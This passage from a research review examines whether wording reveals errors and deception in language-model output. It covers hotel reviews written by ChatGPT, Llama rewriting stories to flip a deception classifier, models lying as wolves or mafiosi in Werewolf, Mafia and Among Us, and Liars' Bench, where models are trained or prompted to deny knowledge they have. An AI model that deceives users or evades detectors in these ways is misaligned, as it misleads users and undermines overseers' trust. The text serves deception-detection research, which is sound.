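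| Pressing for Reasoning | Asks for an explanation or evidence | "justify", "because", "explain why" | "share", "thinking", "thoughts" | 15–17% |
| Keeping Everyone Together | Gets students to listen to each other | "class", "shared", "orienting" | "agreement", "explain", "question" | 26–38% |
| Getting Students to Relate | Asks students to react to a classmate | "classmate", "peer", "react" | "connect", "link", "interaction" | 49–58% |

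None of these words is a hedge. "Exactly" here means that the teacher repeated the student's exact words, though it can be a booster in other contexts. Most of the words in right explanations come from the definition of the label or mean nearly the same as something in it.

A classifier can use such words to check whether an explanation fits its label. In one wrong explanation of Restating, the model wrote that the teacher repeated part of a student's answer while "changing the words". That is Revoicing by definition, so the explanation contradicts the label, and a reader with the definitions could spot the mistake however confident the model sounded. This check is useful, but it detects a mismatch between the explanation and the label, not uncertainty.

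The words can also help a classifier by revealing which label the model chose. Suppose half of the explanations were for Pressing for Reasoning, with 16% of the labels right, and half were for Pressing for Accuracy, with 62% right. A classifier that recognized the two labels from their vocabulary could call every Pressing for Reasoning label wrong and every Pressing for Accuracy label right. It would be correct 73% of the time without distinguishing between explanations for the same label. To find out how much of the 81.1% comes from this shortcut, the researchers could have compared their classifier with one given only the assigned label and the model that chose it.

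The shortcut could also explain the link between hedges and errors. Most Revoicing labels were wrong. Explanations of Revoicing also often describe a student's idea, so they are more likely than others to repeat a student's "might". Comparing right and wrong explanations of the same label would remove this effect, but the LIWC results pool all six labels.

### What certainty markers alone might predict

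Ahtisham and colleagues did not test a classifier that used only certainty markers. The most common markers may even have been missing from their main classifier's input, because they removed English stop words before training. These are frequent words, such as "the", that researchers often discard as uninformative. They don't name their list, but scikit-learn's *stop_words.py*, the list in a popular machine-learning library, includes "might", "could", "may" and "perhaps", as well as "because", "therefore" and "not". They write one of their settings in scikit-learn's notation, which makes this list a plausible choice. But "because" appears among the predictive words, so they may have used a shorter list.

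If the library's list was used, the classifier reached 81.1% while relying very little on hedges. "Possibly" and "probably" would have remained, but none of the words reported as most predictive resembles them.

Hedges may reveal few errors even though wrong explanations were five times as likely to contain one. If, for example, 10% of wrong explanations and 2% of right ones contained a hedge, a detector based on hedges would miss 90% of the errors and have an AUROC of 0.54. Hedges were a similarly weak signal in the factual answers that Sadi and colleagues studied. Even when a question lacked a key detail, so that the models had to guess what it referred to, they hedged in only 27.3% of their wrong answers, compared with 16.4% of their right ones.

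A model may also have no doubt to express when it mislabels an utterance. The experts' coding manual lists "How did you solve it?" as an example of Pressing for Accuracy and "How did you know?" as an example of Pressing for Reasoning. A model given only the definitions could easily label both questions Pressing for Reasoning with equal confidence.

### Other labels, models and tasks

A separate classifier for each label worked well for Pressing for Accuracy, with an F1 of 0.86, and for Restating, with 0.78. Getting Students to Relate reached only 0.46, up from 0.15 with the general classifier. Vanacore and Kizilcec's figures suggest that about half of these labels were right, so a rule that called all of them right would score at least 0.66. The classifier may still be more useful than that rule, because F1 doesn't count correctly identified wrong labels, but its score is not evidence that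 it works well.

Wrong explanations were generally longer than right ones, which Ahtisham and colleagues interpret as waffling. But for the label Getting Students to Relate, the right explanations were longer, probably because they had to describe a teacher and two students. For this label, a rule that flagged long explanations as wrong would therefore be more likely to flag right explanations than wrong ones.

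The results also varied between models. The random forest's F1 was above 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3 but 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and some of the other classifiers scored only about 0.70 on Claude. The researchers suggest that Claude's explanations of wrong labels are more like its explanations of right ones, and that detection may get harder as models write more fluently. F1 also tends to be lower when the scored class is smaller, and in Vanacore and Kizilcec's study, an average of 38% of Claude's labels were right across the six moves, compared with 44% of GPT-5's. A classifier that called every label right would score about 0.55 on Claude and 0.61 on GPT-5, so this could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

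The researchers acknowledge that the vocabulary may be specific to mathematics lessons and propose testing it in other subjects. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar limitation in software that identifies talk moves directly, which is accurate only to the extent that a setting resembles the training data. The word "verbatim" would not help anyone judge whether a model had correctly labeled a medical record or a legal contract. Someone could train a new classifier for those tasks in the same way, but experts would first need to check many of the model's labels, and the work might have to be repeated for another model.

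## Human deception cues in reviews and stories written by models

Most theories of human deception are about accounts of events, such as an alibi or a description of a trip. A language model can write such accounts, but it has no experiences to base them on. Researchers have therefore checked whether these texts contain the cues people leave when they make something up. They began with hotel reviews because a large collection of real and invented ones already existed.

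### Real and invented hotel reviews

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, collected 400 real and 400 invented reviews of the 20 most popular hotels in Chicago. The real ones were five-star TripAdvisor reviews. The researchers left out those by first-time reviewers, which are more likely to be fake, and matched the lengths of the rest to those of the invented reviews. They paid 400 people in the United States a dollar each to write the invented reviews. Each person got a hotel's name and website and had to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, positive review in the voice of a guest.

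Three students judged 160 of the reviews and got 53%, 57% and 62% right. Only the best of them did significantly better than chance. All three tended to believe what they read, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. A classifier based on LIWC's word categories got 76.8% right, and one that used single words and pairs of words got 89.6%. Combining the two raised the figure only to 89.8%. The researchers tested each classifier on hotels that were not in its training data, so it could not succeed by memorizing facts about particular hotels.

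Words such as "floor", "bathroom" and "small" pointed to a real review, while "luxury", "vacation", "husband" and "Chicago" pointed to an invented one. Science News' *In online reviews, patterns in vocabulary can betray deceit* gives the example of a real review that mentions a room on the 23rd floor and an umbrella in the closet. Its example of an invented one mentions a husband and a wedding that was "absolutely gorgeous", where the booster "absolutely" only strengthens the praise.

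Only some of the cues from earlier research held up. Exclusive words, such as "but" and "without", were more common in real reviews, as they were in honest statements in Newman and colleagues' experiments. But "I" was among the strongest signs of an invented review, the opposite of what distancing predicts, and invented reviews had more positive and fewer negative emotion words. Ott and colleagues attribute both reversals to the task. The writers had to praise the hotel, and they probably said "I" often to make it more believable that they had been there.

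The researchers also conclude that real reviews contained more sensory and concrete language, as Reality Monitoring predicts. Words such as "floor" and "bathroom" support the claim about concrete language, but the evidence on sensory language is less clear. In the LIWC classifier, the categories for seeing, feeling and general perception all pointed to invented reviews, and only hearing pointed to real ones. These weights are hard to interpret individually because the categories overlap, but they do not show that real guests used more sensory words. LIWC's categories for tentative and certainty words were not among the 15 with the largest weights for either real or invented reviews.

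According to Science News, the team repeated the analysis with reviews from Hotels.com, which accepts reviews only from people who booked through the site. This makes fakes less likely among the reviews treated as real, but a classifier could still succeed by distinguishing paid crowd workers from travelers.

### "Inherently false" reviews

Two studies added a third kind of review to this corpus by having ChatGPT write about the same hotels. ChatGPT never stayed at any of them, so a sentence such as "I slept like a baby every night" cannot be true. In *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text*, Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2023) call such text inherently deceptive, and later "inherently false", to distinguish it from the intentional deception of a person who pretends to have been a guest.

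The term "inherently false" applies only to claims of personal experience. If ChatGPT writes that a hotel is close to the lake, that may well be correct. An inherently false review is not clearly a lie. It contradicts what ChatGPT would presumably say if someone asked whether it had ever slept in a hotel. But Ren and colleagues require an intent to be believed, which is missing here because the user who requested the review knows that nobody stayed there. Readers are deceived only once a person posts the review as a guest's opinion.

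Markowitz and colleagues compared texts written by ChatGPT and by people, using 1,200 hotel reviews in one study and 900 news headlines in another. In both, ChatGPT's texts were more analytic, emotional and descriptive, and harder to read. Classifiers distinguished the two with 66% to 86% accuracy.

*MAiDE-up* (Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea, 2024), a bigger collection, shows how large such differences can be. It contains 10,000 real reviews from Booking.com and 10,000 written by GPT-4. The reviews cover hotels in ten capital cities and are in ten languages, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones. The table gives the averages for the 2,000 English reviews, with effect sizes calculated from the published averages and spreads. A positive effect size means that GPT-4's reviews scored higher.

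| | Real | GPT-4 | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic style | 11.9 | 18.6 | 1.11 |
| Adjectives, % of words | 13.7 | 15.5 | 0.25 |
| Reading ease | 66.3 | 54.6 | −0.49 |
| Length in words | 49.2 | 55.7 | 0.15 |

The score for analytic style adds up articles and prepositions and subtracts pronouns, auxiliary verbs, adverbs, conjunctions and negations. It is high for dense, formal prose with many nouns, and low for chatty prose. The reading ease score depends on the length of sentences and words, and is higher for text that is easier to read.

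The difference in analytic style is very large in English, but there is almost none in French (effect size −0.02) or Chinese (0.05). For adjectives, the effect is 0.70 in Russian and −0.25 in German, where the real reviews are more descriptive. Across all ten languages, none of the three style scores alone classified more than 61% of the reviews correctly, although the researchers could not calculate every score for every language. A language model they trained on the texts themselves classified 94.8% correctly.

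### Falsity or authorship

In the MAiDE-up data, every false review comes from GPT-4 and every real one from a person. A feature that separates the two groups may therefore show that a text is false, or only that a machine wrote it. The three-part corpus is more helpful because its false reviews come from both people and ChatGPT. A feature that marks falsity should separate real reviews from the ones people invented, but not those invented reviews from ChatGPT's.

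Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023) made these comparisons in *I Slept Like a Baby*, using 400 reviews of each kind. They used models trained mostly on social-media posts to estimate 13 traits of each writer from the wording, including age, empathy and five dimensions of personality. ChatGPT has no age or personality, so for its reviews these numbers only summarize the vocabulary. The researchers also tried simpler features. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of groups.

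| | Real vs. invented, both by people | Invented by people vs. ChatGPT | Real vs. ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 traits | 0.678 | 0.925 | 0.966 |
| Text length and word length | 0.585 | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| LIWC categories | 0.815 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Words and short phrases | 0.826 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

All four sets of features separate ChatGPT's reviews from people's invented ones almost perfectly, but do much worse at separating people's real reviews from their invented ones. A marker of falsity would produce the opposite result. Word count and average word length alone are enough to recognize ChatGPT, though they are nearly useless for recognizing a person who made up a stay. The AUROC of 0.966 for separating ChatGPT's reviews from those of real guests is therefore a poor measure of how well wording reveals deception.

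Giorgi and colleagues see some evidence of a common style of deception, because ChatGPT's reviews resembled people's invented reviews more than real ones. They report this for 11 of the 13 traits, but the distances in their tables support it for only nine, and for some of these the difference is tiny. The resemblance also has a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT and the crowd workers were both told to write positive reviews, while the guests wrote on their own initiative.

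One similarity between the studies does fit the idea that neither writer had been to the hotel. "Chicago" was a leading sign of an invented review in the 2011 corpus, and GPT-4's English reviews in MAiDE-up also named cities more often than real ones did. Real reviews in both collections mentioned bathrooms more often. A writer who knows only a hotel's name and location has little else to mention. These differences would then be signs of missing information, and they would probably fade if the writer, human or machine, had a detailed description to work from.

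The signs of machine authorship also depend on the model and its instructions. ChatGPT's reviews varied less than people's on most of the 13 traits. In a smaller check, Giorgi and colleagues found that GPT-4's reviews were closer to human ones and no longer differed significantly from them in estimated age and gender. For MAiDE-up, the researchers told GPT-4 to keep its style, tone and sentence structure consistent, which partly explains why those reviews are uniform.

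People can use these signs too. Ten native speakers who read a sample of the MAiDE-up reviews classified 71.5% correctly, far more than the students who judged the 2011 corpus. The readers told Ignat and colleagues they tended to label complex and formal reviews as machine-written. They were apparently detecting machine writing rather than deception, and the same habit would lead them to reject a truthful review that a guest had polished with a chatbot.

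None of these studies includes such a review. To separate falsity from authorship completely, researchers would also need true accounts in a model's wording, for example a person's true story rewritten by a model.

### Rewriting true and invented stories

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, rewrite short personal stories. The stories come from Hippocorpus, a collection in which some participants described memorable events from their own lives and others made up a story from a brief summary of such an event. The researchers trained a classifier on about 4,500 of these stories, and it distinguished true from invented stories with 78% accuracy on 505 new ones.

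The rewriting task used only stories that the classifier had labeled correctly with at least 80% confidence. Each rewriter got one story and had to revise it so that the classifier's label changed from "deceptive" to "truthful" or the reverse. The meaning had to stay the same, the text had to sound natural, and its length could change by at most 20 words. After each attempt, the rewriter saw the new label and confidence. The task ended when the label changed or after ten attempts. People and Llama got the same instructions.

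The researchers then excluded people who failed attention checks and Llama's rewrites that were too short. They also had other participants rate whether each rewritten story still fit a summary of the original, and removed the 70 human rewrites with the lowest ratings. This left 223 stories rewritten by people and 278 by Llama.

As a control, the researchers had Llama paraphrase the same stories once, without mentioning deception or a classifier. The table shows how often the label changed.

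| | Invented story labeled true | True story labeled invented |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama, first attempt | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama, plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

People succeeded about half the time, both at making invented stories pass as true and at making true stories seem invented. Llama nearly always succeeded at the first task but almost never at the second. Pfründer and colleagues had correctly predicted that people would be better at making true stories seem invented. They had also predicted that people would need fewer attempts overall, but Llama needed fewer.

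Much of Llama's success came from paraphrasing alone. More than a third of the invented stories passed as true after a single plain paraphrase. Asking Llama to make them sound truthful raised that share by 18.4 percentage points. On the first attempt, asking it to make true stories seem invented worked no better than paraphrasing them. Either way, the classifier's confidence that they were true fell by about one point on average.

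Some of the change could be regression to the mean. The researchers had selected stories with extreme scores, and almost any alteration is likely to make an extreme score less extreme. But this should have affected both kinds of story, since both had passed the same 80% threshold. Under plain paraphrasing, the true stories kept their scores, while the classifier's confidence that the invented stories were invented fell by 32 points. Llama's ordinary way of rewriting a text therefore seems to have moved it towards what this classifier labels as true.

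After Llama's rewriting, the classifier could still partly separate the stories, with an AUROC of 0.77. Their AUROC before the rewriting was 1, because the classifier had classified all the selected stories correctly with high confidence. Pfründer and colleagues instead compare the 0.77 with the classifier's 0.86 on the full test set, which makes the loss look small. People's rewrites reduced the AUROC further, to 0.59, because people could move stories in both directions.

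### What changed in the wording

To find out what the rewriters had changed, the researchers measured 30 features of each story before and after rewriting. Most of the features come from theories of deception. The table shows the average change in three of them. "To true" means an attempt to make an invented story seem true, and "to invented" means the reverse. The table gives words about thinking as a percentage of all words.

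| | People, to true | People, to invented | Llama, to true | Llama, to invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about thinking | −0.91 | +1.93 | −1.36 | −2.32 |
| Reality Monitoring score | +0.81 | −2.96 | +2.26 | +2.57 |
| Reading ease | −12.5 | −5.7 | −32.3 | −37.6 |

People changed the first two features in the directions that Reality Monitoring predicts. They removed words about thinking to make a story seem true and added them to make it seem invented. Llama removed them in both cases, and removed more when asked to make a story seem invented. In the version of LIWC that the researchers used, this category includes tentative and certainty words as well as words such as "think" and "know". Some of the deleted words may therefore have been hedges or boosters, but the paper does not report these types of words separately.

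The rise in Llama's Reality Monitoring score looks as if the model had added sensory and contextual detail, but it had mostly added emotion. The score is a sum of percentages:

Reality Monitoring = perceptual words + contextual words + emotion words − words about thinking.

Averaged over both tasks, Llama's score rose by 2.39. Perceptual words rose by only 0.59, and contextual words, which concern space, time and motion, fell by 2.05. Words about thinking fell by 1.77, which raised the score by the same amount. Emotion words must therefore have risen by about 2.08 to account for the rest of the increase. The stories became vaguer by other measures too. Llama's versions had fewer expressions of time and quantity, and their words were less concrete on average.

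One of the paper's examples is an invented story about taking a niece out for waffles, which mentions picking her up "around 9am". A participant kept this as "around 9 in the morning", while Llama left the time out and added a closing line about the chance to "create lasting memories". By the standards of Reality Monitoring and the verifiability approach, Llama's version should seem less like a real memory. Yet the classifier's confidence that the story was invented fell from 84% to 50%. The participant's version did better and was labeled "truthful" on the first attempt.

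All four differences that Markowitz and colleagues found in ChatGPT's reviews also appear in Llama's rewrites. Analytic style scores rose by 27 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and reading ease fell by 35 points. Positive emotion words rose by 1.8 per 100 words and adjectives by 2.2. When people did the rewriting, analytic style, positive emotion and adjectives hardly changed.

Llama's rewrites of true stories provide the comparison that the hotel studies lacked. They still describe events that happened, but they show the same features as model-written hotel reviews that weren't based on a real stay. In these texts, the features therefore reflect the model's wording, not whether the content is true. A classifier using the 30 features distinguished Llama's rewrites from the originals without error on 114 test texts. The same method was right 70% of the time for people's rewrites. Anyone who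 treated a formal, upbeat and adjective-rich style as a sign of fabrication would reject many true accounts that a chatbot had edited.

### Why the model could not make the truth sound invented

Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working idea of how invented stories sound, even if they can't describe it, while the model lacks one. They suggest that training for helpful and honest answers may explain this. In such training, honesty mostly means factual accuracy, so a model might learn to associate deception with false content and not with a style. If so, Llama would have had nothing to change, because the instructions ruled out changes to the content.

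The experiment does not test this explanation. Testing it would require a version of the model from before this training. Llama's usual style could also explain the failure. If that style pushes a text strongly towards "true" on this classifier, it could hide any signs of invention that the model adds, so Llama might fail even if it has some idea of how invented stories sound.

In a preliminary comparison, two other open models also reduced the classifier's confidence more for invented stories than for true ones. Google's Gemma 4 reduced it by an average of 46 points for invented stories and 10 for true ones, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 reduced it by 35 and 17. The researchers chose Llama for the main experiment because it was the most effective of the three, so its 90.6% is probably higher than a typical model would achieve.

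People may also have had an advantage over Llama. Some of their true stories may have seemed invented because they had changed what happened as well as how they told it. Raters found that people's rewrites fit the summaries less well than Llama's did. The researchers removed some of the people's rewrites, but only enough to make the difference in fit between the remaining ones and the originals inconclusive.

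### What the classifier had learned

The classifier had learned to distinguish recalled from imagined stories in one collection, and it was poor at detecting deception in other kinds of text. It got only 57% right on the hotel corpus, which by then had grown to 1,600 reviews, 59% on courtroom statements, and 51% on honest and dishonest opinions. When it labels a rewritten story "truthful" or "deceptive", the label shows whether the text more closely resembles the recalled or the imagined stories in that collection. A different classifier might rely on other features and be harder or easier for Llama to mislead.

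The invented stories were not lies in the usual sense either, because people made up the events from a summary when researchers asked them to, with nothing to hide and no suspicious listener. Llama was also rewriting other people's accounts, so the results cannot show how its wording changes when it asserts something it would otherwise deny.

They matter more directly to people who want to use such a classifier on human statements. A witness might have a chatbot translate a statement or tidy up its grammar without meaning to mislead anyone. Pfründer and colleagues warn that any such rephrasing could make a false account pass as true, as it did for 35.4% of the invented stories in their control. A classifier for that purpose would have to be shown to work on edited statements as well as original ones.

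## The language of models assigned to lie in games

Deceivers in hidden-role games have a secret and an audience trying to discover it, unlike people who invent stories for researchers. In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players are secretly killers who know each other, while everyone else knows only their own role. The killers remove a player each night, and all the survivors debate and vote someone out each day. The game ends when the killers are gone or there are enough of them to win.

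The game records every player's role, so researchers can compare the speech of players who need to deceive with that of players who mostly don't. The same model can also play on either side, which avoids a problem with the hotel reviews, where the honest and dishonest writers were different kinds of people.

### Twelve models play Werewolf in Chinese

In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 150 games from an online competition between 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept 5,404 public speeches and left out the wolves' private discussions at night. They scored each speech on 12 features, using word lists similar to LIWC's. One list covers certainty, and two others, "uncertainty" and "hedging", cover the words this report calls hedges.

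Each game had four wolves and eight good players. Four of the good players were ordinary villagers, and the others had special roles that affected what they talked about. The seer, for example, can check one player each night and often reports the result the next day. One of the wolves, the wolf king, can shoot someone when he dies and often pretends to have a special role.

Cui and colleagues first compared all the wolves with all the good players. They then compared only ordinary wolves (1,394 speeches) with ordinary villagers (1,791 speeches), adjusting for the model and the length of the speech. The table gives differences in word-list matches per 100 words, with positive numbers meaning more matches for wolves. The last column gives the AUROC of a detector that uses only that row's feature, without the adjustments, to tell ordinary wolves from ordinary villagers.

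| | All roles, unadjusted | Ordinary roles, adjusted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.073 | +0.074 | 0.52 |
| Uncertainty | +0.062 | +0.072 | 0.51 |
| Hedging | +0.049 | +0.059 | 0.51 |
| References to self | +0.025 | +0.036 | 0.51 |
| References to others | +0.125 | +0.147 | 0.55 |
| Emotional intensifiers | +0.136 | +0.139 | 0.57 |
| Trust | +0.017 | +0.018 | 0.51 |
| Aggression | −0.082 | −0.122 | 0.44 |

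The eight differences that were statistically significant at first all remained so, and words for logical reasoning narrowly became a ninth. The differences are therefore unlikely to come from special roles, the mix of models or the length of the speeches. But they are very small. The platform cuts speeches off at 240 characters, so the difference in certainty amounts to less than one extra match in five speeches.

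The largest AUROC depends on a single word in the list of emotional intensifiers, *tai* ("too"). Without it, the adjusted difference falls from 0.139 to 0.002. One wolf used the word to argue about evidence rather than to express emotion, calling two matching reports "too much of a coincidence". A villager used it to call another player's vote too absurd.

Wolves used more boosters and more hedges. These increases nearly cancel out in a net stance score (certainty minus uncertainty), leaving a difference of only 0.002.

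The researchers also tested whether a prompt alone could produce such changes. They took 200 moments when a villager had spoken, showed six models the preceding public speeches, and had them write the next one. When the prompt described the model as a wolf who wanted to speak like a villager, certainty rose by 0.164, uncertainty by 0.053 and hedging by 0.098, compared with a prompt that described it as a villager. The state of the game was the same, so it can't explain the increases. But the prompts differed in both the role and the goal of the speech, and either could have changed the wording.

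Three people who knew the game rated 392 speeches without knowing the speakers' roles. They judged that wolves defended themselves more excessively, made more effort to seem trustworthy, focused more on themselves and sounded more emotional. Wolves also used more certainty words, but counting those words doesn't show whether confident claims are justified, and the raters did not find that wolves made more confident claims on a weak basis.

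### Wolves compared with human liars

Some of these differences are the opposite of those found in people. *The Mafiascum Dataset* (de Ruiter and Kachergis, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues, which found that liars use fewer tentative words and first-person pronouns than honest people, and more anger words. The model wolves used more hedges, referred to themselves more and were less aggressive. Like human liars, though, they referred to others more.

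Most of the studies in that meta-analysis were not about games, so human Mafia players are a closer comparison. De Ruiter and Kachergis studied 685 games played on an internet forum. They tested 18 features based on cues from the meta-analysis. Only six differed significantly between the mafia and the other players, and four of those differed in the opposite direction from the meta-analysis. The mafia used significantly more third-person pronouns, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their use of tentative words or first-person pronouns.

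Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022), in *Putting the Con in Context*, likewise found that human mafiosi referred to other players more often than bystanders did. In five hand-labeled games, mafiosi did so 2.00 times each and bystanders 1.06 times. But mafiosi also wrote about twice as many messages per player across all 44 games, which could account for the difference. In the five hand-labeled games, only bystanders ever expressed confusion.

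Of these differences, only talking more about others appears consistently in both model and human players. An obvious explanation is that a killer wants the group to suspect someone else. Cui and colleagues had no human players for comparison, so the other differences might be peculiar to models, or they might come from the Chinese language or this version of the rules.

### GPT-4o and human players in Mafia

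In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) directly compared Mafia games played by GPT-4o with games played by humans. They ran 35 GPT-4o games, each with two mafiosi and eight bystanders. GPT-4-Turbo then read the transcripts without the roles and guessed which two players were the mafia. It did the same for 28 of the human games that Ibraheem and colleagues had collected.

| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
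|---|---|---|
| Found at least one mafioso | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Found both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The difference in the detector's results is too small to support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that models deceive better than people do. The detector judged most games several times, once for each day of play, so the percentages come from 111 and 87 transcripts of only 35 and 28 games. Even if all those transcripts were independent, a gap of six points could easily arise by chance. The gap also shrinks to about four points after subtracting the results expected from guessing. On the fourth day the order reversed, and the detector found at least one mafioso in seven of nine model games and five of eight human ones.

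The transcripts also differed greatly in length. GPT-4o averaged 110 words per message and people averaged six, so a typical model game had about 29,500 words and a typical human game about 430. The researchers doubt that the length overwhelmed the detector, because it did better when it saw more days of play. But each extra day also adds votes and deaths, and the detector's explanations mentioned both. In this game, anyone killed at night must be a bystander. Ruling out two such victims among ten players raises the chance of guessing at least one mafioso from 38% to 46%, without any attention to wording. The experiment therefore can't show how much the players' language revealed.

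### Vague statements in Among Us

Among Us is a similar game set on a spaceship, where "impostors" kill "crewmates" who are trying to complete tasks. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of Llama 3.2 play 1,100 text-based games. The players made 34,882 usable statements in the meetings where they decided whom to eject.

The researchers used Gemini to sort deceptive speech into three kinds. Falsification means stating something false, such as "I was in Medbay the whole time" when the speaker was elsewhere. Concealment means leaving out a relevant fact. Equivocation means being misleadingly vague, as in "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened". Equivocation made up 91.2% of the total, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The remaining 6.0% were missing or impossible to classify.

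Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the models preferred ambiguity to outright lies, perhaps because their training penalizes falsehoods more than vagueness. If so, hedges might help detect deception. But the paper lists no category for honest statements, and it reports the three kinds of deception for crewmates as well as impostors. A crewmate who was near Storage and saw nothing could truthfully say the same sentence. Without an honest category, any vague statement may have been labeled "equivocation".

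The players also said little that could be true or false. In a separate analysis, Gemini classed 98% of all statements as directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next", which can mislead but can't be false. Statements of fact made up only 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what crewmates said.

Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections (a correlation of about 0.57), which the researchers interpret as a response to suspicion. However, games with more ejections also tend to have more meetings, and more meetings produce more statements of every kind. Directives rose with equivocation just as strongly.

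### What a role label proves

Kao and colleagues count everything a mafioso says as a lie because the role is deceptive. Ibraheem and colleagues, whose human games the study uses, reject this inference. A lie is a property of a statement, and a speaker who intends to deceive can still say many true things.

Suppose a wolf says, "Player 3 voted against player 5 yesterday, and I'm sure player 7 is a wolf." The first half is true and anyone can check it. The second half is a lie if player 7 is a villager, because wolves know who their teammates are. A villager who said the same words would be making an honest mistake about player 7, because villagers don't know who the wolves are. Players on the villagers' side also have reasons to lie, since a seer who admits to the role may be the wolves' next victim.

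The same problem applies to hedges. Ibraheem and colleagues quote a mafioso who said it was "a little early to tell" whom to eliminate, although the mafia know everyone's role. A bystander could say this honestly. Deceivers may therefore hedge more because the game requires them to feign ignorance, and a model might not hedge more when it answers a user's factual question with a lie.

A player's role can change its vocabulary a great deal without deception. Cui and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished wolves, including the wolf king, from villagers with 88.1% accuracy. The same method distinguished good players with special roles from villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although both groups were on the honest side. Guessing would get about 50% in either case. The accuracies may be too high, because speeches from one game could appear in both the training and test data, but this affects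 both comparisons. High accuracy at recognizing wolves is therefore not evidence that the classifier has found signs of lying.

Wolves on winning teams used fewer aggressive and uncertain words than wolves on losing teams. Restraint may help them win, or a team that is ahead may have less reason to attack anyone. Either way, the wording would vary with the state of the game even if the number of lies stayed the same.

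Finally, the game's rules call for a wolf to mislead, and all the other players expect it. Ren and colleagues left obvious role-play out of their honesty test for a similar reason. A model may also have learned how people playing wolves usually talk from transcripts of Werewolf games, and could reproduce that style whether or not a particular statement was false. A model that deceives a trusting user might use quite different wording.

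### Labels for individual statements

To separate the effect of lying from that of the role, researchers would need to know which of a wolf's statements are lies. If a share p of wolf speech consists of lies, then

difference between roles = p × (lies − villager speech) + (1 − p) × (other wolf speech − villager speech),

where each term stands for the rate of some feature, such as certainty words. Suppose a fifth of wolf speech consists of lies. The difference of 0.074 in certainty could then mean that lies have 0.37 more certainty words per 100 words than villager speech, and that wolves otherwise talk like villagers. Certainty words would be a much better deception cue than the table suggests. But the same 0.074 would result if wolves used slightly more certainty words all the time, in which case these words would not help anyone pick out the lies. Role labels can't distinguish the two.

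In *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025) labeled 2,360 statements from videos of people playing a version of Werewolf as true, false or neutral. A statement counts as true if it follows from what the speaker knew at the time, false if its opposite follows, and neutral otherwise. Honest mistakes therefore don't count as false. Most statements were neutral, including over 90% of questions to other players. Lies were concentrated in players' claims about their own roles. Among novices, 18.9% of these claims were false, compared with 51.6% among experienced players. A study that counts everything a deceiver says as a lie would therefore mostly measure neutral statements.

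Peskov et al. (2020) collected 17,289 messages from human players of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal. Players marked whether each message they sent was meant to be truthful, and the study found that they strategically combined truths with lies.

Asking models to do the same is less reliable. In *WOLF*, a Werewolf experiment by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), models marked 56 of 74 statements (76%) as deceptive when they played werewolves and 107 of 150 (71%) when they played villagers, who have far less reason to deceive. The paper's abstract gives 31% for werewolves, which does not match these counts. The labels may partly reflect a loose definition of deception, since they include leaving something out.

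Listeners' suspicions are also a poor guide to whether a message is a lie. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) studied Diplomacy games between people and Cicero, an AI system from Meta. The human players thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, even though people broke more commitments than Cicero did. Senders had marked only five of the 162 suspected human messages as lies.

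Comparing what models say with what they do can provide a more objective check. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), models playing a game about sustainability announced what they would do on the next turn. Their announcements did not match their actions 44% of the time when the rules did not permit lying, and 65% of the time when the rules permitted it. The paper counts every mismatch as dishonest, but a player that announces an attack and then doesn't carry it out may have changed its plan. The label should depend on what the model intended when it made the announcement.

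Claims to be the seer in Werewolf are promising to study because players' assigned roles determine whether the claims are true. Cui and colleagues roughly compared real seers with wolves whose speeches contained words associated with the seer. These wolves used 0.105 more aggressive words per 100 words than the seers did, whereas ordinary wolves used fewer than villagers. The difference might reflect how a wolf defends a false claim. But selecting wolves by these words also included those who were only discussing another player's claim to be the seer.

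## Lies and honest answers in the same words

*Liars' Bench*, a collection that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, labels individual answers as lies or honest, whereas a player's role in a game shows only who has a reason to lie. It contains 72,863 answers in seven datasets, written by four open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 and Gemma 3 27B. Some of the lies are about what the model itself knows. A model can deny knowing something in exactly the same words whether the denial is true or false, so researchers can use these answers to test a deception cue with the wording held fixed.

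### How the benchmark establishes a lie

The researchers establish a model's belief by questioning it repeatedly without giving it a reason to lie. The datasets differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, describe four of them:

- In Convincing Game, the prompt tells the model to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
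- In Gender Secret, researchers have trained the model to know the user's gender and deny knowing it.
- In Harm-Pressure Choice, the model gets a multiple-choice question about biology or cybersecurity from someone with a harmful purpose. An answer is a lie if it contradicts the one the model normally gives.
- In Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, the model only has to say whether it knows the answer to such a question. It lies if it denies knowledge it has.

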